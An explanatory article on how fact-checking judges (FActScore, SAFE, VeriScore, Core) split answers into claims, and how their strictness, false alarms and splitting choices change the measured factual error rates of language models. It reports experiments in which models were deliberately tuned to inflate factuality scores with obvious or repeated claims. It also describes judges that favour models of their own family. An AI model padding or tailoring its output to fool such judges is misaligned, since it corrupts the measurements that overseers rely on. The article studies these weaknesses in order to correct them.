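# How the strictness of fact-checking judges changes the measured factual error rates of language models

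## How a factual error rate is measured

A factual error rate is the share of a language model's statements, or of its answers, that are found to be wrong when checked. Developers report these rates when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare models or to see whether a change in training made a model more reliable. Such measurements are needed because a language model writes equally fluent text whether or not the content is true.

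Checking by hand is slow and expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid people about $4 to check each short machine-written biography, because a single biography contained between 26 and 41 separate facts. The checker, called the judge, is therefore now usually a program, typically a second language model with access to a search engine or a reference text. It splits an answer into claims (single checkable statements), looks for evidence on each claim, and gives each a verdict. The claim-level error rate is the number of wrong claims divided by the number of claims checked. The response-level error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one error.

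This process is mostly mechanical, but each step involves a decision about what to count, and two judges that decide differently can produce very different error rates for the same text.

### One answer, from text to rate

Suppose someone asks a model about Marrick Lighthouse, a fictional building on a fictional island, and gets this answer:

> Marrick Lighthouse is a lighthouse on the north coast of Sorrel. Ada Venn designed it, and it opened in 1874. The tower is 40 metres tall, and its first keeper was a former ship's carpenter. The lamp still uses its original lens, and no ship has struck the reef below since 1990.

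The judge first splits the four sentences into claims and replaces the pronouns, since nobody can check "it opened in 1874" without knowing what "it" is. A judge that splits finely gets eight claims. Suppose it then searches for evidence and finds an encyclopedia page about the lighthouse and a local museum's catalogue.

| | Claim | What the search turns up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marrick Lighthouse is a lighthouse. | The encyclopedia page agrees, unsurprisingly |
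| 2 | Marrick Lighthouse is on the north coast of Sorrel. | The encyclopedia page agrees |
| 3 | Ada Venn designed Marrick Lighthouse. | The encyclopedia page agrees |
| 4 | Marrick Lighthouse opened in 1874. | The encyclopedia page gives 1887 |
| 5 | The tower is 40 metres tall. | The encyclopedia page gives 39.6 metres |
| 6 | The first keeper was a former ship's carpenter. | Nothing either way |
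| 7 | The lamp still uses its original lens. | The museum catalogue agrees; the encyclopedia page doesn't cover the lens |
| 8 | No ship has struck the reef since 1990. | The encyclopedia page agrees, and adds that the harbour closed in 1989 and ships stopped passing |

The opening date is plainly wrong, but several other claims are harder to classify. The claim that the lighthouse is a lighthouse is *trivially true*, meaning it is correct but useless to the reader. The height is *trivially false* because rounding has made it wrong by 40 centimetres. The claim about the reef is *technically true*. It is accurate, but a reader will probably take it as praise for the lamp, when in fact there are no longer any ships that could be wrecked there. The claim about the keeper is *unsettled* because the judge can neither confirm nor refute it.

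A forgiving judge flags the opening date and lets everything else pass. One wrong claim out of eight makes a claim-level error rate of 12.5%. The response-level rate is 100%, since the only answer in the sample contains an error. (With a few hundred answers the response-level rate becomes informative, though it still tends to rise with length, because a longer answer has more places to go wrong.)

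### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Today's judges mostly descend from three designs that researchers published in 2023 and 2024.

In FActScore, the earliest of these methods, Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 4.4 atomic facts per sentence. Human annotators labelled each fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. A system's score is the fraction of its facts that are supported, averaged over the requests it answered. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine, scored 71.5%. Min and colleagues then built an automatic version, in which a language model reads retrieved Wikipedia passages and labels each fact true or false.

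The definition depends on the stated assumptions that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every fact has equal weight. Equal weighting means that a wrong middle initial counts as much as a wrong birthplace.

The measured error rate also depends on whether irrelevant facts are counted in the total. The published label percentages reproduce the published scores only if they are, so irrelevant facts lower the score as much as unsupported ones do. This matters a lot for PerplexityAI, whose answers had 64.9% supported, 11.1% unsupported and 14.8% irrelevant facts (the rest is abstentions). The share of facts without support is 28.5% if irrelevant facts are counted and, by rough arithmetic, about 15% if they are excluded.

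SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Jerry Wei and colleagues released in 2024, checks facts using Google Search instead of a fixed Wikipedia source. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. A language model splits the answer into facts, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and checks whether it is relevant to the question. For each relevant fact, the model writes search queries (five by default), runs them, and reasons about the results to reach a verdict. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists the possible labels as supported, irrelevant and unsupported. Checking each answer took Zhao and colleagues about 28 minutes and $0.49.

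Wei's group released SAFE together with LongFact, a set of GPT-4-written questions about objects and concepts across 38 topics. The original evaluation used only the object questions and added a request for as many details and examples as possible, a procedure that *FactAlign* (2024) later copied. This request makes the typical LongFact answer long and dense with facts, so it is convenient to judge but not much like an ordinary chat reply.

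Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) developed VeriScore in response to FActScore and SAFE. They objected that both methods extract every claim, including opinions and personal anecdotes (one extracted claim was "I am 1000% better"), and then penalise the model when no web page supports it. They also tried SAFE's extraction steps on five texts and found that the relevance check discarded 11% of 211 claims, though more than half of the discarded claims were relevant. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning claims that describe a single event or state in enough detail to check. It uses each claim as a search query and checks the claim against up to ten results. A claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it and contradict none.

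Song and colleagues originally planned for VeriScore to label each claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Three annotators then labelled 320 claims by hand and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because so few claims were contradicted, Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported". This is a defensible engineering choice, but it counts 45% of those claims as unsupported when the evidence contradicted under 3%.

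The main score that SAFE and VeriScore report is F1@K, which is not an error rate. It combines precision P (supported claims divided by all claims) with a kind of recall R (supported claims divided by a target number K, capped at 1) as 2PR / (P + R). In VeriScore, K is the median number of claims that models produce for that type of question. If the judge finds seven verifiable claims in the lighthouse answer and supports five of them, and K is 10, then P is 0.71, R is 0.50 and F1@K is 0.59. Subtracting F1@K from 1 gives 41%, although the judge withheld support from only 29% of the claims, because F1@K also penalizes the answer for having fewer than 10 supported claims.

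Later systems keep the same basic procedure but change some of the steps. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, counted about 60 model calls and searches for VeriScore to process one 14-sentence answer with 23 claims, so they trained a single model to split an answer into claims and judge them in one pass. *LLMpedia* (2026), a study of encyclopedia articles written by language models, prompts its judge for at most ten claims per article. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, check structurally simple sentences whole and split only the complicated ones. Their judge can answer "not enough information", but the main experiment again counts that verdict as "not supported".

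### Checking against the world or against a document

All of these judges check *factuality*, meaning whether a statement is true of the world. Other tests measure *faithfulness*, meaning whether a statement follows from a supplied document, usually the source text of a summary. The two kinds of test use many of the same methods, and papers call failures of factuality and faithfulness alike "hallucination". According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the word first referred to text that had no grounding in the input and was only later extended to text that is wrong about the world.

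The answers can come apart in both directions. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, imagine a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. Someone asks the model where the Games took place according to the document, and the model replies "Paris". True, and unfaithful. Or suppose the lighthouse answer had been a summary of a tourist brochure with a misprint in it. If the brochure had 1874 as the opening date, then the date is faithful and false. (Bang and colleagues go further and want to reserve "hallucination" for conflict with the input or with the model's training data, so that a model whose training stopped in 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games is out of date but not hallucinating. Few error rates follow that usage.)

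The confusion distorts measured error rates when a benchmark has short reference answers. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formally define the two criteria in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is bad if it contains any claim that the reference doesn't support. Under factual correctness, it is bad only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference or a specific factual claim that is false. The criteria agree when an answer gives only the correct fact, when it is wrong, and when it adds a false detail to a correct fact, but they disagree when the added detail is true and missing from the reference. A judge that compares answers with a two-word reference can therefore penalize a model for adding correct information, and the result will still be called a hallucination rate.

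FActScore sits somewhere in the middle. It aims at factuality, but it defines truth as support from a chosen source.

### Four settings that make a judge strict or lenient

**What counts as a claim.** *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example of a sentence about an athlete who was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. A judge can treat the sentence as one claim or split it into three, about the medal, the venue and the date. If only the date is wrong, the sentence's error rate is 100% when it counts as one claim and 33% when it counts as three. In the lighthouse example, a judge that treats each sentence as one claim and objects only to the opening date finds one error in four claims, or 25%, compared with 12.5% under the finer split.

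Trivially true claims lower the error rate by increasing its denominator. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Core* that a model could get a perfect score on a biography of Joe Biden by repeating ten times that Biden is a human. Splitters also produce such claims when no model is trying to game the score. Song and colleagues, for example, found that SAFE had extracted "3.2 is a number". Seven more such claims would lower the lighthouse answer's error rate from 12.5% to 6.7% without correcting the wrong date.

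**What evidence the judge requires.** FActScore checks a biography against one Wikipedia page. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This is true and appears on the film's page, but the claim fails because it isn't on Flaherty's page. The claim about the lighthouse's lens is also true, but a judge that accepts only the encyclopedia page can't confirm it.

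A judge can count an unsettled claim, such as the one about the ship's carpenter, as correct (one error in eight, 12.5%), leave it out of the calculation (one in seven, 14.3%) or count it as an error (two in eight, 25%). FActScore and VeriScore count unsettled claims as errors. The argument for this is that a model shouldn't assert what nobody can confirm, but the rate then depends partly on how good the search was and how much has been written about the subject.

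Whether a small error counts depends on what the reader needs the claim for. An error of 40 centimetres doesn't matter to someone planning a visit to the tower, but it might matter to someone certifying it for aircraft warning lights. The same strictness setting also has to handle the claim about the reef, which is literally true but misleading in what it leads the reader to infer. *Beware of deception* (2023) calls such a statement a half-truth, and gives the example of a claim that electronic gadgets are mandatory for a census, which omits that the government will provide them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats half-truths as a limit of those methods, because a claim can be logically sound and still mislead, and catching that is part of a professional fact-checker's job. Judges that check one claim at a time are poorly suited to catching half-truths, because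 splitting a text into claims tends to remove the context that made it misleading. Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may not suit text with deliberate or implicit deception.

Here is the lighthouse answer again, starting with the lenient judge and making the judging stricter one change at a time. Each row keeps the changes above it.

| Change to the judge | Errors | Claims | Claim-level error rate |
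|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient starting point: only the opening date counts | 1 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Drop the trivially true claim | 1 | 7 | 14.3% |
| Accept only the encyclopedia page as evidence | 1 | 7 | 14.3% |
| Count unsettled claims as errors | 3 | 7 | 42.9% |
| Count the rounded height | 4 | 7 | 57.1% |
| Count the misleading claim about the reef | 5 | 7 | 71.4% |

The order of the changes affects how much each one appears to matter. Narrowing the evidence appears to have no effect because it only moves the claim about the lens from confirmed to unsettled. That claim adds to the error count one row later, when unsettled claims start to count as errors. It is one of the five errors in the last row even though it is true, so a stricter judge is not necessarily more accurate.

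The response-level rate is 100% throughout because every judge marks the opening date as wrong. If the model had got the date right, the lenient judge would find no errors in the answer, while the strict judge would still find four. Over a batch of similar answers, the response-level rate would then be 0% under the lenient judge and 100% under the strict one.

### "Strict" in two opposite senses

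Papers in this area use "strict" for two things that push the error rate in opposite directions.

One kind of strictness is toward the model. Valjakka and colleagues use "strict faithfulness" for a criterion that penalises even correct elaborations and so finds more errors. Min and colleagues' "strictest definition" of support likewise requires backing for every piece of information in a sentence.

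The other kind is strictness toward whoever alleges an error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited AI scribes, which are programs that draft a doctor's notes from the conversation with the patient. One set of model runs proposed candidate errors, and reviewing models were then told to refute each candidate if refuting it was at all defensible, which Fox and colleagues call the strict instruction. On a sample of 1,295 candidates, a reviewing model confirmed 9.3% under the strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one, so this kind of strictness reduces the number of errors counted.

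From here on, a strict judge means one that counts more statements as errors in the same answers. Fox and colleagues required their reviewers to hold each flag to a high burden of proof, and raising that burden lowers the measured error rate. A single pipeline can combine a strict judge with a high burden of proof. Suppose the strict judge at the bottom of the table passed its five flags on the lighthouse answer to a reviewer with instructions like theirs. The reviewer would reject the flags on the rounded height, the lens, the carpenter and the reef, since someone could reasonably defend each of those statements. Only the flag on the opening date would remain, and the error rate would fall from 71.4% back to 14.3%.

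## What an imperfect judge does to the rate, in arithmetic

Changing the rules raised the lighthouse answer's error rate from 12.5% to 71.4%. Even when everyone agrees on the rules, a judge misses some wrong claims and flags some correct ones. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong claims that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct claims that it flags.

Call the true error rate e, the sensitivity s and the false-alarm rate f. Wrong claims make up a share e of the text, and the judge flags s of them, which adds s × e to the measured rate. Correct claims make up the remaining 1 − e, and the judge flags f of those. The measured rate m is therefore, on average,

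m = s × e + f × (1 − e)

Epidemiologists use the same equation for medical tests, with e as the true prevalence of a disease and m as its apparent prevalence. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the law of total probability and apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The rapid test had a sensitivity of 0.941 and a false-alarm rate of 0.031, and with those values the best estimate of the true prevalence is only 2.4%. (It is a rough estimate, since the false-alarm rate came from just 32 uninfected people.)

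Suppose a language model writes 4,000 claims, of which 200, or 5%, are wrong. Suppose also that a strict judge and a lenient judge check them, with sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.50 and false-alarm rates of 0.05 and 0.01, respectively. All of these figures are hypothetical.

| Illustration: 5% of claims wrong | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 160 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
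| Correct claims flagged | 190 of 3,800 | 38 of 3,800 |
| All flags | 350 | 138 |
| Measured error rate | 8.75% | 3.45% |

The strict judge's measured error rate is two and a half times the lenient judge's for the same text, and the true rate of 5% lies between them.

Whether a judge overstates or understates the error rate depends on the true rate, e, as well as on the judge's strictness. The two kinds of mistake cancel when e equals f / (f + 1 − s), which is 20% for the strict judge and about 2% for the lenient one. Below that point a judge reports too many errors, and above it too few. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the equivalent condition for accuracy in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In their example, a judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so it understates accuracy whenever true accuracy is above 75%.

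All of this assumes a standard for "truly wrong". The strict judge's flag on the lighthouse lens is a false alarm by any standard, because the claim is true. Its flag on the rounded height is a correct detection if 40 centimetres matter and a false alarm if they don't. Two readers can therefore calculate different values of s and f for the same judge from the same verdicts.

### Why false alarms dominate when errors are rare

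When 5% of claims are wrong, there are nineteen correct claims for every wrong one, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce many false flags. Raising the false-alarm rate f by one percentage point adds 0.95 points to the measured error rate, while raising the sensitivity s by one point adds only 0.05. In the illustration, 190 of the strict judge's 350 flags (54%) are on correct claims.

The proportion gets worse as the model gets better. Here are the same two illustrative judges at four true error rates.

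| True rate | Strict judge: measured rate | Strict judge: flags that are false alarms | Lenient judge: measured rate | Lenient judge: flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.0% | 20% | 10.8% | 7% |
| 5% | 8.75% | 54% | 3.45% | 28% |
| 2.5% | 6.9% | 71% | 2.2% | 44% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 86% | 1.5% | 66% |

A judge that was good enough for older models may not be good enough for newer ones. Min and colleagues found about 42% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies unsupported in 2023. If 42% of claims really were wrong, only 8% of the strict judge's flags would be false alarms. If 1% were wrong, most of its flags would be.

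NashNova Research's *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial questions, illustrates how large this effect can be. Its auditor first checks whether a claim appears in the agent's record of what it looked up and calculated, then whether the evidence confirms or refutes the claim. If claims had counted as hallucinations just for being missing from the record, between 43% and 91% of the flagged claims would have been false alarms, because the second check confirmed them.

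A judge with low sensitivity misses real errors, and in the extreme case it misses all of them. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor automated transaction agents, the judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

### How a halving becomes a fall of a fifth

Developers often report improvement in relative terms, for example that a new model makes half as many errors as the old one. Suppose the illustrative model's true error rate halves, from 5% to 2.5%. The strict judge's measured rate falls by about 21%, from 8.75% to 6.9%, and the lenient judge's falls by about 36%, from 3.45% to 2.2%. Both judges understate the 50% improvement, the strict judge by more.

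Rearranging the equation shows why:

m = f + (s − f) × e

A model that made no errors would still get a measured rate of f, and this floor stays the same as the model improves. It accounts for 5 of the strict judge's original 8.75 points, but only 1 of the lenient judge's 3.45.

Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, give a formula for the distortion, which they developed for planning studies of medical databases. Let R be the true ratio of the new error rate to the old one, e the old true rate, and L the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. Then

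measured ratio = R + (1 − R) / (e × (L − 1) + 1)

L is 16 for the strict judge and 50 for the lenient one. With R = 0.5 and e = 0.05, the measured ratios are 0.79 and 0.64, the same falls of 21% and 36% as before. The lenient judge does better here because its L is higher, not because it is lenient. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 would flag more than the lenient judge and also track relative improvement more closely.

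If the judge raises no false alarms, the floor disappears and the measured ratio is exactly right, however many errors the judge misses. Moore, Amin and colleagues (2014), in *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies*, make this point about research that matches people's records to death or disease registers. In their example, the true risks in two groups are 10% and 5%, a ratio of 2, but a matching procedure with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 produces a ratio of 1.46. They conclude that avoiding false matches matters more than finding every true one, particularly for rare events.

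A true drop of 2.5 percentage points is multiplied by s − f, so it appears as 1.9 points under the strict judge and 1.2 under the lenient one. The strict judge's result is closer to the true absolute improvement but further from the true relative improvement. Two developers' claims that errors "fell by a third" can't be compared unless their judges make mistakes at similar rates.

### When two models keep their order, and when they swap

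If a judge has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate for two models, the difference between their measured rates is (s − f) times the true difference. As long as s is larger than f, an imperfect judge still ranks the better model ahead on average, even though its absolute rates are wrong. But the measured difference is smaller than the true one, so sampling noise can more easily hide it.

The guarantee no longer holds when the judge's error rates differ between models. In another illustration, the judge catches 80% of errors from both models. Model A gets 5% of its claims wrong and model B gets 4% wrong, so B is more accurate. But the judge's false-alarm rate is 2% for A and 4% for B.

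- Model A: 0.80 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 5.9%
- Model B: 0.80 × 4% + 0.04 × 96% = 7.0%

The worse model gets the lower measured error rate. Even a false-alarm rate of 2.9% for B would have reversed the ranking, because B's true advantage adds only 0.8 points to the measured gap.

Nothing about this example is far-fetched. Suppose model B likes to include obscure details that are true but poorly documented. A judge that counts unsettled claims as errors will raise more false alarms on B's answers than on A's. A developer could also lower the measured rate by training a model to stick to well-documented facts. If the strict judge's false-alarm rate on the model fell from 5% to 2% while the true error rate stayed at 5%, the measured rate would drop from 8.75% to 5.9%, an apparent improvement of a third. (Readers might still prefer the new answers, but the model would be no more accurate.)

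Differences in sensitivity can also reverse a ranking. If the judge catches only half of A's errors but 80% of B's, with a false-alarm rate of 1% for both, A measures 3.45% and B measures 4.2%. Such a difference can arise when the judge shares a model's misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) marked models' answers against a judge model's own answers, and found that the judge accepted wrong answers when it had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the judge's own provider or family.

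Medical research has the same problem when a test works better in one group of patients than in another. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated a five-percentage-point difference in sensitivity between vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. The estimated odds ratio was 9% too high when sensitivity was higher in the vaccinated group, and 4% too low when it was higher in the unvaccinated group.

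A reversal of this kind also happened with real language models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark whole answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark whose correct answers are known. In biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, because both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were Qwen's. In mathematics, the models were practically tied (a true gap of 0.3 points), and the judges looked about equally reliable on both. The raw verdicts still put Gemma 4.6 and 3.8 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie. These are accuracy scores on exam questions, and claim-level error rates might be distorted more or less. Still, a small lead measured by an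 automatic judge is weak evidence of a real difference unless someone has checked the judge on both models.

If people measure s and f for each model by labelling a sample of claims, they can solve the equation to estimate the true rates.

### Smaller claims, lower rates, more flags

So far, the number of claims has stayed fixed. Splitting a sentence into more claims lowers the error rate, as with the sentence about the athlete's medal. If one detail is wrong, the rate is 100% when the sentence counts as one claim and 20% when it counts as five.

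Splitting sentences into smaller claims also gives the judge more correct claims to flag by mistake. In an illustrative text of 100 sentences, five contain one wrong detail each. If each sentence is one claim, the true rate is 5%, and the strict judge raises about 4 correct flags and 4.75 false alarms. If the judge splits every sentence into five claims, the true rate drops to 1% (5 wrong out of 500). The strict judge still raises about 4 correct flags, but it also raises almost 25 false alarms on the 495 correct claims. The measured rate falls from 8.75% to 5.75%, while the number of flags more than triples.

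This calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate on long and short claims, which is doubtful. A short claim may be easier to look up, or it may have lost the context that made it clear. Sensitivity must therefore be measured on claims of the same size as those in the rate. The correction in *Catching One in Five* has this problem. Its sensitivity of about 0.2 is for patterns of defects, but the equation requires the sensitivity for individual conversation turns. The study therefore presents its corrected rates only as order-of-magnitude illustrations.

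### From claims to whole answers

A reader who wants to know whether an answer is free of errors needs the response-level rate. If each claim has a chance e of being wrong, independently of the others, then each is right with probability 1 − e, and all n claims in an answer are right with probability (1 − e)^n. The share of answers with at least one error is what remains:

response-level rate = 1 − (1 − e)^n

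If 5% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, 40% of ten-claim answers and 64% of twenty-claim answers contain at least one error. Even a perfect judge can therefore rank two models in opposite orders depending on whether it counts wrong claims or answers with errors. A model with 4% of its claims wrong and twenty claims per answer has errors in 56% of its answers, compared with 40% for a model with 5% wrong and ten claims per answer.

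The judge's mistakes also accumulate. The strict judge has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of flagging at least one claim in a ten-claim answer with no errors, and the lenient judge has a 10% chance. Testing herds for disease raises the same problem. As *Serological Patterns of Brucellosis, Leptospirosis and Q Fever in Bos indicus Cattle* explains, the chance of correctly clearing an uninfected herd depends on the test's false-alarm rate and falls as more animals are tested. For the illustrative model with 5% of claims wrong, 40% of ten-claim answers contain an error. Assuming that flags are independent too, the strict judge would flag 60% of ten-claim answers and the lenient judge 30%.

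The formula assumes that errors are independent, which may not be true. If a model confuses two people with the same name, it may get the birthplace, career and date of death wrong in the same answer. This clustering concentrates the errors in fewer answers. If 100 answers of ten claims each contain 50 wrong claims in total, the claim-level error rate is 5% however the errors are distributed. But the response-level rate could be anywhere from 5%, if every claim in five answers is wrong, to 50%, if no answer has more than one error. The formula's 40% applies when errors fall at random.

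The amount of clustering varies between systems, as the figures of Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, show. They tested eight systems that look up legal texts before answering, and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or didn't support it. One system built on GPT-4 averaged 13.5 claims per answer on European data-protection law, with 2.9% hallucinated. The formula predicts that 33% of its answers contain at least one such claim, and the measured figure was 31%. A system built on the much smaller Llama3-8B averaged 6.1 claims per answer on civil law, with 17.9% hallucinated. Here the formula predicts 70%, and the measured figure was only 46%. (The 17.9% seems to be an average of each answer's own rate. Pooling all the claims gives about 15%, which still predicts 63%.)

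*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found clustered hallucinations in a much smaller sample of 40 responses to questions about documents. Only 12 responses contained any, but Gemini's faulty responses averaged four hallucinations each and NotebookLM's averaged three.

Plant scientists describe clustering with an effective sample size, the number of independent plants that would give the same chance of finding at least one diseased plant. In *Incidence, Spatial Pattern and Temporal Progress of Fusarium Wilt of Bananas*, plots of 36 plants behaved like about 14 independent ones. By the same calculation, the six claims in a typical answer from the Llama system behaved like about three. The claim-level rate does not determine this effective number, so converting a published claim-level rate into a response-level rate requires knowing how many errors each answer contains.

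## Experiments that change how answers are split into claims

Splitting text into smaller claims should lower the measured error rate, unless the judge makes more mistakes on the smaller claims. Several groups have tested this by splitting the same answers in different ways and running the same judge on each set of claims, so any change in the error rate comes from the measurement.

### Six splitting methods on the same biographies

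*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) reused the biographies that Min's group had released with FActScore. Twelve language models had each written biographies of 500 people. A small Llama model with access to Wikipedia passages judged every set of claims.

Four of the six splitting methods prompt a version of GPT-3.5 with worked examples. They are FActScore's prompt, a prompt by Chen and colleagues that uses the same examples with a different instruction, a prompt from the WiCE dataset, and a new prompt whose examples follow Bertrand Russell's logical atomism. Each claim in those last examples states one property of one thing or one relation between two things. A fifth method also gives GPT-3.5 a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The sixth, PredPatt, applies rules to the grammatical analysis to extract claims, and GPT-3.5 only turns the resulting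 fragments into readable sentences.

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | DecompScore | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| Chen prompt | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% |
| Russell-style prompt | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% |

As error rates, these scores range from about 65% to 76% for identical text. But the coarsest and finest splitters have the same average score, even though the finest produces more than twice as many claims. Fine splitting separates a wrong detail from the correct ones around it, but it can also count one error several times. For example, the FActScore prompt often produces a claim and then the same claim with a detail added, so if the first is wrong, the second is too.

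The equal averages also hide changes in opposite directions. Moving from the WiCE prompt to the Russell-style prompt lowers GPT-4's score from 54.8% to 51.1% and raises the score of Dolly 12B, a much weaker model, from 13.9% to 16.5%. The gap between them shrinks by about six points. (FActScore penalises short answers, and a coarse splitter makes an answer look shorter, which may account for some of Dolly's gain.)

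GPT-4 ranks first under all five prompted methods, but under PredPatt it scores 35.6%, behind ChatGPT at 36.8% and Alpaca 65B at 36.5%. This is probably because PredPatt garbles some models' sentences more than others. Only 83% of the claims it took from GPT-4's biographies followed from the original sentences, compared with 94% for Alpaca 65B. The reversal fits the arithmetic for a judge whose false-alarm rate differs between models, except that here the splitter causes the false alarms.

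Smaller changes to the splitter have less effect. Cutting the number of examples in the FActScore prompt moved the average score by less than a tenth of a point. It also reversed the ranking of two closely matched models, as Vicuna 7B fell from 35.2% to 34.9% and Vicuna 13B rose from 34.1% to 35.7%.

DecompScore, the third column of the table, is the average number of claims per biography that follow from the sentence they were extracted from. It measures the quality of the splitter, so the judge checks each claim against the original sentence instead of Wikipedia. Four of PredPatt's claims per biography fail this check. For example, PredPatt extracted "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about John Nash's two degrees.

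Wanner and colleagues treat a higher DecompScore as better, because a method that covers everything in a sentence and separates it fully will produce more valid claims. But a splitter can also raise its DecompScore by stating the same fact twice. There is also no agreed number of claims that a sentence should yield. The researchers split one sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death and legacy into 15 claims by hand, while their Russell-style prompt produced eight.

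They recommend discarding claims that don't follow from the original sentence, then judging the rest. For the FActScore prompt, this removed under 3% of claims and raised the average score from 35.3% to 38.0%. If all the claims were pooled, removing so few could add only about one point, so invented claims can't explain the whole increase. Refusals may explain part of the rest, since the data still contained answers such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information", which the splitters also processed.

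### How obvious and repeated claims inflate a score

Jiang and colleagues tested how much a model could raise its FActScore by stating the obvious or repeating itself. They tuned Mistral 7B and the much smaller GPT-2 to write two kinds of bad biography, one full of statements that are true of almost anybody and one that repeats easy facts in different words. Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 54.0%, its obvious ones 83.0% and its repetitive ones 78.0%, so stating the obvious cut its measured error rate from 46% to 17%. GPT-2 scored 82.2% with obvious statements.

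Padding can also hide real errors. In a second experiment, Jiang's group took ordinary biographies, had GPT-3.5 falsify each supported claim with 50% probability, and appended sentences from the tuned models. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

Their remedy, Core, sits between the splitter and the judge and selects which claims to check. Suppose a splitter turns the sentence about Marrick Lighthouse's opening into three claims: that it opened, that it opened in the nineteenth century, and that it opened in 1874. The true date is 1887, so only the third claim is wrong and the error rate is 33%, even though the only specific detail in the sentence is wrong.

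1. A small language model checks whether each claim follows from its source sentence. At least a set share of the claims that Core finally selects must pass. All three do here.
2. The same kind of check compares the claims with one another. If one claim follows from another, Core can keep only one of the two. Opening in 1874 implies opening in the nineteenth century, which implies opening, so only one of the three can stay.
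3. Core weights each claim by how much it adds to a list of statements that hold for nearly every subject of that type. For biographies, the list includes "X is a person" and "X exists". A model estimates the probability p(c | h) that claim c is true given a listed statement h, and the weight is the smallest value of −log p(c | h) over the list. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 0.99 weighs 0.01 and one with a probability of 0.01 weighs 4.6.
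4. An optimisation program chooses the permitted set of claims with the greatest total weight. Here that is the single claim about 1874.
5. The judge checks only the chosen claims. The error rate for the lighthouse sentence becomes 100%.

The weighting also prevents a model from getting partial credit by asserting contradictory claims. If a text says that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails, one claim must be right, so scoring the two separately would give 50%. Core selects the combined claim that the coin landed both ways, because this claim is so improbable that it outweighs the other two together, and the text scores zero.

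Here are the scores for Mistral's three kinds of text, before and after Core.

| Text and scoring method | Ordinary | Obvious | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0% → 49.6% | 83.0% → 36.2% | 78.0% → 21.9% |
| Biographies, FActScore with Russell-style splitting | 53.9% → 48.3% | 75.9% → 43.6% | 78.1% → 26.0% |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7% → 61.3% | 84.8% → 29.6% | 80.6% → 14.5% |
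| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5% → 79.7% | 88.7% → 40.4% | 87.9% → 26.4% |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9% → 78.3% | 86.7% → 53.7% | 84.9% → 32.7% |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4% → 71.3% | 83.6% → 4.2% | 87.3% → 1.8% |

The large drops are in scores for text that Jiang's group designed to cheat the metric. Scores for ordinary answers fall by 0.4 to 12.1 points, so obvious and overlapping claims distort most of them only modestly. The exception is the medical answers. Although the answers themselves are unchanged, their implied error rate rises by nearly three quarters, from 16.6% to 28.7%.

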